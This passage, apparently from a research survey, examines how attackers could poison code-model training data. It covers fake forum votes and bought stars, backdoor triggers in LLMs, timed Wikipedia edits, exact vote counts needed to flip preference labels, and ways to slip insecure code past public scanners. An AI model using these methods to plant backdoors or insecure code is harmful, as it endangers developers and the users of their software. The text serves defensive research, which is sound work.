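If an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, developers can't rely on a huge dataset to dilute it. But 250 documents may not be enough to change how a model answers an ordinary certificate question. Clean documents almost never contain the attacker's trigger, so they don't contradict the poisoned ones. In *LLM Hypnosis*, too, the ordinary data was mostly about other subjects. Stack Overflow, by contrast, has many honest answers about certificates, and some of them are secure. Neither study tested whether many good examples on the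 same question would cancel out the bad ones.

The pattern may not hold for every kind of preference training either. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a 2023 attack by Rando and Tramèr failed to create a universal backdoor when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. (A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger.) Souly and colleagues also note that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they never tested whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

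### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Clean data can also have the opposite effect. Clarke and colleagues told the model Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German.

The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A new copy trained on the mixture answered 72% of questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it didn't. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

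In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always appear together, so training can link the hidden tendency to the task. The clean lists have the same task without the tendency, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula for how strongly the trigger brings out the behavior, on a scale from 0 to 1:

strength = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

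Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The value of q ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poison except for the trigger and the behavior. The constants a and c describe how readily the model links the behavior to the task or to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the strength is 0.03 with 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated data leaves it at 0.03.

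The formula doesn't cover every result. One smaller model learned the German habit without clean data once it had enough poisoned examples. The effect also appeared in a test closer to ordinary AI training, where the poisoned examples paired an instruction to game the grading criteria with answers that did so. When given that instruction, a model trained on these examples alone gave harmful or otherwise misaligned replies 6.7% of the time. The rate was 15.7% when the examples made up 20% of a mixture with normal answers to similar tasks. With general coding exercises as the clean data, it was 8.8%.

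A developer who suspects a voting ring might train a small model on the ring's posts alone to see whether it misbehaves. That model could behave normally even if a model trained on the full dataset learns a backdoor from the same posts. This could happen if the ring's posts share a feature that similar honest posts lack, such as a signature phrase. This is an inference, since the study did not involve votes or insecure code. The study also used small models and mostly light fine-tuning, and did not test training from scratch.

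### Getting bad content into the training copy

The idea of using false popularity to poison a coding model goes back at least to *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020). The attacker in that paper could add files to public code projects. These files led code completion models to suggest obsolete connection protocols or ECB, an encryption mode that reveals patterns because it encrypts identical blocks of data identically. In a stronger attack, where the attacker could train the model directly, the chance that ECB was the top suggestion rose from 0% to 100%.

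Schuster and colleagues also argued that an attacker could buy stars to get a project into the training data. At the time, about 600 stars would put a project among the top 5,000 for Python. At 2024 prices, 600 stars would cost between $60 and $1,200. The researchers put the poisoned files into the training data themselves, so they did not test whether buying stars would work.

An attacker may also benefit from good timing. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined Wikipedia, which regularly offers copies of its articles for download. It found that an attacker could predict when a given article would be copied and make a malicious edit just before then. The edit would stay in the copy even if an editor removed it from Wikipedia minutes later.

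False votes could work the same way if an attacker knows when a site makes its public copies. If the site cancels a false vote after a day, a vote cast at a random time will rarely appear in a quarterly copy, but one cast a few hours before the copy almost certainly will. Quick fraud detection therefore protects a predictable copy less well than it protects the live site. A developer could compare two copies made a few weeks apart and distrust scores that jumped just before the first and fell back by the second.

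Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, came closest to testing the whole route from a public page to a trained model. In their experiment, the attacker could post comments but not vote. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted the comments into saved web pages and ran the pages through the filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

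About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who tried random pages would therefore succeed on about 0.13% of them and need roughly 190,000 attempts to plant 250 comments. Most attempts would fail only because the page has no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments, and could post on all of them, would need about 6,300 attempts.

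Those 250 comments may not be equivalent to the 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments averaged 37.5 words. Matching the total amount of poisoned text would take more than 8,000 comments in the final dataset. Neither study shows whether the number of items or the amount of text matters more.

Graf and colleagues tested the effect on models separately, by seeding the training data with set amounts of text that favored one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.001% of the data, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favored company 63.7% of the time, up from 52.5%. After further training as an assistant, the figure was 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model, so the later training had removed most of the effect. It might not do the same for insecure code, especially if the later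 data rarely covers certificates.

### The untested full chain

No published experiment seems to have followed false votes from a public forum, through a real training filter, to insecure code from a model. The existing studies each cover part of the route:

| Study | Could the attacker write content? | Could the attacker vote or set labels? | Did the data pass a realistic filter? | What changed in the output |
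|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts only | Yes, by rating replies | No | Certificate checks turned off |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes, as corrections | Yes, by submitting them | Yes, basic code rules | An obsolete protocol |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Yes | Yes, directly | No | Praise or criticism of a target |
| Fu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in one attack | No | Planted names, worse answers |
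| Souly and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Gibberish, harmful replies |
| Clarke and colleagues | Yes | No | No | German, misaligned replies |
| Schuster and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Insecure encryption |
| Graf and colleagues | Yes, as comments | No | Yes, in a simulation | Preference for a company |

Evidence from outside these experiments shows that voting rings and fake stars exist, and that published pipelines have used votes and stars to choose or label data. But nobody has shown that a realistic number of false forum votes would change enough labels to affect a coding model, or that the effect would survive the developer's later training. The success rates in these experiments can't be multiplied together to estimate how often a complete attack would work, because they come from different attackers, models and goals.

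Researchers could test most steps of the attack without touching a live site. They could take an old copy of Stack Exchange, add simulated votes to answers that experts have labelled insecure, and build preference pairs with a published rule such as Anthropic's or WorldPM's. They would then train a preference model on those pairs, use it to train a coding model, and give the coding model ordinary programming tasks. Repeating the experiment with the same number of votes added to randomly chosen answers would show whether the attack did more harm than random noise.

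The simulation could start with the 644 insecure Java answers that Chen, Fischer and colleagues labelled in 2019, although only those with a safer answer on the same page could provide a useful pair. It would still leave out the site's fraud detection. Researchers would need the company's help to include that, because its records of cancelled votes are not public.

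## How many false votes change a label, and labels that do not depend on votes

False votes can change what a model learns only if they change a label. The number of votes needed can be calculated from developers' published rules. Suppose a page has two answers. The honest one has 14 upvotes, and the asker has not accepted it. The attacker's answer starts with no votes. Assume that nobody else votes and the site doesn't cancel any votes. The figures that follow come only from applying the rules to this example, and nobody has tested them.

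### The price of one label

With a cut-off of 3, the attacker needs three false votes. The honest answer's 14 votes make no difference, because the cut-off applies to each answer separately. If the label goes to the answer with the most net votes instead, the attacker needs 15.

The formula of Askell and colleagues compares grades, which rise with the logarithm of the votes and include a bonus of 1 for acceptance:

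- The honest answer gets log₂(1 + 14) = 3.91, which rounds to a grade of 4.
- Without acceptance, the attacker's answer needs a grade of 5, so log₂(1 + v) must be at least 4.5. That makes v at least 21.6, or 22 votes.
- With acceptance, the bonus supplies one grade, so log₂(1 + v) only has to reach 3.5. That makes v at least 10.3, or 11 votes.

Because of the rounding, the price without acceptance is 22 for any honest answer with 11 to 21 votes.

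Acceptance reduces the number of false votes an attacker needs, but only the account that asked the question can accept an answer. Most training pages are old, and the original askers control their acceptance marks. The attacker could post a new question, but would have to wait for an honest answer to collect 14 votes. It would be easier to find an old page where the asker has already accepted an insecure answer. If that answer has 8 genuine votes, 3 false ones are enough.

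Changing a label takes even fewer false votes on pages with little voting. If the honest answer has one vote, two false votes are enough for the attacker to get the label under both the plain comparison and Anthropic's formula. Typical C and C++ answers had a score of 0 or 1, so many labels would take no more than two false votes to change.

The number of accounts matters more than the number of votes, because one account can vote on any number of pages. The same 22 accounts could change the label on 100 pages like the example, although their 2,200 votes might leave a pattern that the site can detect. Under the traditional rules, two upvotes on an answer earn a new account enough reputation to upvote. Eight accounts that can also downvote would be enough to win the plain comparison, because they would raise the attacker's answer to 8 and lower the honest one to 6.

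### What a minimum margin does

A developer can increase the number of false votes needed to reverse a label by using only pairs in which one answer leads by a clear margin. But an attacker can also gain by getting an honestly labeled pair thrown out, and requiring a margin means this takes fewer false votes.

| Rule | Votes to get the honest pair dropped | Votes to reverse the label |
|---|---|---|
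| Any lead in net votes | 14 | 15 |
| A lead of at least 5 | 10 | 19 |
| A lead of at least 11 | 4 | 25 |
| Anthropic's formula | 11 | 22 |
| Anthropic's formula, attacker's answer accepted | 5 | 11 |

Suppose ten pages each have a safe and an unsafe answer, and the safe one leads on five of them. If the attacker gets those five pairs dropped, every remaining label favors the unsafe answer, even though the attacker reversed no labels.

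The number of false votes needed to change a label also depends on whether the required lead is a percentage or a fixed number. Against 14 votes, the 30% lead that Rosset and colleagues required takes 19 votes, the same as a fixed lead of 5. Against 140 votes, the 30% rule requires 182 and the fixed lead only 145. Against a single vote, the 30% rule requires 2 and the fixed lead 6, so the fixed lead better protects pages with few votes.

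Labels that reflect the size of the lead also increase the number of false votes an attacker needs. With VPO's formula and c = 1, 15 false votes against 14 honest ones move the target only to 0.52, which should have little effect on training. The attacker would need 59 false votes to move it to 0.80.

### Why treating all accounts alike fails

These estimates all assume that the attacker has to work for each account. One person who secretly runs many accounts, known as Sybil accounts, can add votes with almost no effort. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that a large class of reputation rules can be manipulated this way.

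The theorem models a site as a network of accounts, where an arrow from one account to another records how much the first trusts the second. A reputation rule uses the whole network to compute a score for each account. An attacker can add accounts and draw any arrows from them, but can't change how honest users rate each other. A rule is Sybil-proof in rank if an attacker can never use extra accounts to catch up with someone who previously ranked higher.

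A rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of arrows, so swapping the accounts' names changes nothing. The theorem is that no symmetric rule is Sybil-proof in rank, except a useless one that gives everyone the same reputation.

To see why, suppose the attacker ranks below a respected expert. The attacker copies every other account, including the arrows between them, and connects the copies to their own account exactly as the originals are connected to it. The network now has two identical halves that meet at the attacker. A symmetric rule treats both halves the same, so the attacker's fake expert gets the same reputation as the real one. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a stronger version of the theorem in which the attacker may add only one account.

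A plain vote count is symmetric because it doesn't depend on who cast each vote. The theorem is about ranking accounts, while a training label ranks answers, but attacking a vote count is even simpler because 15 fake accounts can outvote 14 real people without copying a network.

The theorem assumes that new accounts are free and that the rule uses only the network, so it does not prove that every site is defenceless. A site can charge for accounts, check phone numbers or detect that 15 voters share one internet connection. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, also call the definition of Sybil-proofness very strong, because a rule fails it if extra accounts improve the attacker's rank at all. A developer may be satisfied with keeping the improvement small.

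### Measuring trust from chosen accounts

The theorem doesn't apply if a developer chooses a few accounts in advance, such as those of known security engineers, and measures trust outwards from them. This breaks the symmetry because an attacker who copies an engineer's arrows still can't make the developer start from the copy.

The simplest such rule, PathRank, ranks accounts by the shortest chain of trust from the starting point. Fake accounts can't shorten the chain, because some honest account still has to trust one of the attacker's accounts first. Loiseau lists PathRank as Sybil-proof in rank.

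Hopcroft and Sheldon use random walks instead. A walk starts at an account and follows trust arrows at random. At each step it has a fixed chance, typically 15%, of starting again. An account's reputation is the chance that a walk reaches it before restarting. The attacker can't raise this number by changing their own outgoing arrows, because a walk follows those only after it has reached the attacker's account. In PageRank, the similar method Google built its search engine on, a page can often raise its score three- or fourfold by exchanging links with a single partner.

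This method's resistance to fake accounts depends on where the walks start. If every account is equally likely to be the start, an attacker with enough fake accounts can begin almost every walk, reach a reputation of nearly 0.85 and push honest accounts towards zero. Fake accounts give the attacker no advantage if all walks start from a fixed set of trusted accounts.

Vote counting needs more than a good ranking, because votes add up. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, make this point about max-flow, a rule that gives each trust arrow a limited capacity and measures how much trust can flow from the starting account to another. No fake account can get a higher score than the attacker, but the fake accounts' combined score can grow without limit. (Stannat and colleagues describe max-flow as Sybil-proof in rank, while Loiseau's slides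 say it is not. The total matters more here.)

Making all the votes share the same capacity limits what fake accounts can do. Suppose honest accounts have drawn only two arrows to the attacker's group, and each arrow can carry one vote. A thousand fake accounts behind those arrows can then deliver only two votes in total. To beat the honest answer's 14 votes, the attacker would have to win the trust of real people 15 times, which is much harder than creating 15 accounts. However, honest voters with few connections also lose some of their votes.

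This approach suits a training pipeline better than a public website. *Trust Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (DeFigueiredo, Barr and Wu, 2008) argues that any reputation score that everyone has to agree on can be exploited, whereas one measured from a single person's viewpoint need not be. A website usually shows all its visitors the same score. A developer needs a label only for their own model, so nobody else has to accept their choice of starting accounts.

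Access to data is a bigger obstacle. Stack Overflow's public data doesn't show who cast each vote, so only the company could count votes this way. An outside developer could try it with GitHub stars, since a public archive records which account gave each one, but they would still need a record of which accounts trust each other.

### Letting voters earn their influence

A site can also start by trusting no voters, then give more weight to those who turn out to be right. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) summarises one such algorithm, the influence limiter, which Resnick and Sami introduced in 2007.

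The system predicts how much a particular user, the target, will like an item. Each time someone rates the item, the system records how much the rating changed the prediction. When the target later rates the item, raters who made the prediction more accurate gain influence, and those who made it less accurate lose it. A rater who only repeats what the system already predicted gains nothing.

The algorithm limits the damage each rating could do to the rater's past net contribution plus a small starting allowance, c/n. An attacker with n fake accounts can therefore do at most c in total damage, however many items they rate. Resnick and Sami proved this without assuming that most raters are honest.

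This protection also limits honest newcomers, whose ratings have little effect until they have a track record. In a simplified example, a rating at full weight can do at most 1 unit of damage, and a good rater's full-weight ratings help by 0.1 units on average. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, a new account starts at a thousandth of full weight. Each good rating raises the account's weight by 10%, so it takes 73 ratings to reach full weight. Protecting against a million fake accounts instead of a thousand would raise that number to 145.

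The wait therefore grows with the logarithm of n/c, and so does the amount of information the real algorithm discards from each honest rater. Resnick and Sami also proved that any algorithm with the same protection must have a loss of this order in the worst case. Random guessers are sometimes right, so it takes many ratings to tell a lucky one from an expert. If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, the system has to ignore every rater.

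This would be a serious loss on a programming site. A cryptographer who signs up to downvote one dangerous answer has the knowledge needed to judge its security, but that vote would have almost no weight.

The guarantee also covers only the immediate effect of a rating. If a false upvote attracts honest ones, the limiter would not count their effect against the attacker.

### When honest voters miss the danger

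Neither defence adds to what honest voters know about security. Among the hand-labelled Java answers from 2019, the share that was secure hardly changed when only accepted answers were kept. So a perfect defence against false acceptance marks would make little difference, unless fraud had badly distorted that sample.

The influence limiter could make votes a worse guide to security. Suppose the target is an ordinary programmer who upvotes the empty certificate check because it clears the error. Voters who upvoted it earlier gain influence because they predicted this vote correctly, while the expert who downvoted it loses influence for making the prediction worse, despite being right about the code.

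Using a security expert as the target would fix the incentive. The system would learn which voters tend to agree with the expert, and their votes might help label pages the expert never saw. But the developers tested by Liu and colleagues usually missed security differences, so there may be few such voters. The expert would also have to label many answers first, and a model developer could use those labels to train a classifier on the code itself.

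Starting from chosen accounts has a similar weakness. DeFigueiredo and colleagues point out that people trust each other on particular subjects. A security engineer may upvote a coworker's answers about databases, and a rule that follows upvotes would then also count the coworker's opinion on certificates.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol that limits the harm from malicious or incompetent users. Its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if their preferences conflict, so people who care about security could in theory be one such group. But the protocol is meant to help users decide whether to deal with one another, so a developer would have to adapt it to label code.

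### Labels from a scanner

A label can also come from the code itself, in which case false votes have no effect on it. A security scanner is the most direct way to get one. If it flags a share s of the insecure answers and a share f of the secure ones, then keeping only unflagged answers gives:

likelihood ratio = (1 − f) / (1 − s)

Suppose a scanner catches 60% of insecure answers and wrongly flags 10% of secure ones. Removing the flagged answers would keep 90% of the secure answers and 40% of the insecure ones, a ratio of 2.25. In the 2019 Java sample, this would raise the secure share from 55% to 73%. The reputation filter, the best crowd filter in that sample, had a ratio of 1.58 and kept 17% of the secure answers. A scanner with the same 10% false alarm rate would match that ratio by catching only 43% of the insecure answers.

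Those rates are hypothetical. A developer would have to measure the actual rates on the data in question, because a tool can perform much worse than its original study suggests, as DICOS did.

The best measured result comes from Improta and colleagues, whose filter, based mainly on Semgrep, cut security problems in the model's output by about 45%.

### Labels from running the code

Tests are a good label for the correctness of the behavior they check, but a poor label for security unless someone writes them for that purpose. For the certificate question, a security test would have to present an invalid certificate and pass the program only if it refuses to connect. Each kind of weakness needs its own test, and many files in a code collection can't run without the rest of their project.

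The best training method may also differ between pass-or-fail labels and votes. Askell and colleagues compared preference models with models that only imitate good examples. Preference models did much better when the examples had many levels of quality, as with the popularity of Stack Exchange answers. The two methods performed about equally on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a Python function passes its tests. If code is labeled only as secure or insecure, training a model to imitate just the secure examples may therefore work about as well as building preference pairs. None of the yes-or-no tasks concerned security, so this still needs testing.

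### Scoring and rewriting by a language model

A language model can rate code on qualities that are hard to put into rules. For *Seed-Coder*, ByteDance had DeepSeek-V2-Chat rate 222,066 files from 0 to 10 and used the ratings to train a much smaller model, which then scored the whole collection. The ratings covered readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. Reusable code had to be free of logical errors, but security was not rated separately, so a tidy, well-documented function that accepts every certificate could get a high score.

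Scoring models also have biases. When ByteDance applied a similar scorer to web pages about code, documentation sites consistently got high scores because of their orderly format. Forums tended to score lower even when their content was valuable, so the team had to correct for the type of site. Without that correction, filtering by score might remove a security warning in a messy discussion while keeping a neat page with obsolete advice.

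*Seed-Coder* also kept some crowd signals. Its 74 million commits (recorded changes to a project) came from repositories with at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. At 2024 prices, 100 fake stars would cost between $10 and $200. The 100-day requirement is probably a better defence, since most projects with suspected fake stars were active for less than ten days.

Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) compared several content-based methods in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*. They continued training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 50 billion tokens, of which 16% were code, and changed only the code between runs. They measured how often the model solved short Python problems on its first attempt, using HumanEval and a version of it with stricter tests.

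| Treatment of the code | Effect on the data | Gain in problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Drop files that do not compile | 41 million files reduced to 37 million | Some improvement |
| Drop files with a low score from pylint, which checks coding standards | 34% of the remaining files removed | More than 1 point |
| Also drop files that a language model scores below 6 out of 10 | Not used in the final dataset | Less than 1 further point |
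| Rewrite the pylint-filtered files in a consistent style | Files kept and changed | About 7 to 9 points |
| Rewrite them again to be self-contained and efficient | Files kept and changed | About 5 to 6 further points |

The pylint filter improved performance even though it discarded a third of the files, whereas the five-star filters tested for SantaCoder and OpenCoder reduced it. The comparison isn't exact, because the models and the amounts of data differed. In the tests by Fujii and colleagues, no model trained on its code more than once, so filtering did not cause more repetition.

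Rewriting took 22% more computing power than scoring but helped far more. The final dataset, SwallowCode, beat Stack-Edu by 17 points on HumanEval, or by 10 points when Fujii and colleagues started from a different model, Qwen2-7B. Stack-Edu is a collection filtered for educational quality by a model-trained classifier.

Some of this gain may be specific to HumanEval, whose problems are short and self-contained, like the examples that the second rewriting step produces. The rewriting model was also almost nine times the size of the model in training, so it may have passed on some of its knowledge. Fujii and colleagues looked for copies of the test problems in SwallowCode and found none.

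They did not measure security, and rewriting could affect it either way. A strong model might repair an empty certificate check. But the first rewriting step follows a style guide, so it could leave the same insecure check in place with clearer names and better comments. An easy way to find out would be to run a security scanner on the files before and after rewriting.

A developer could also have the scoring model rate security directly, since several AI models did very well on the security pairs that Liu and colleagues built. Those pairs were easier than real code in one respect, because the models only had to choose between two versions of the same program. Rating every file with a strong model would be expensive, but *Seed-Coder* trained a small scorer on about 200,000 ratings, and the same method would work for security if the small model can learn to recognise the weaknesses.

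Attackers can also get past content filters. The poisoned samples of Sun and colleagues, for example, passed basic code rules. Because scanners such as Semgrep and pylint have public rules, an attacker can privately test code against them as often as they like. Once the attacker finds insecure code that a scanner misses, they can post it on any number of pages. A developer who relies on a scanner therefore still has a reason to remove near-duplicates.
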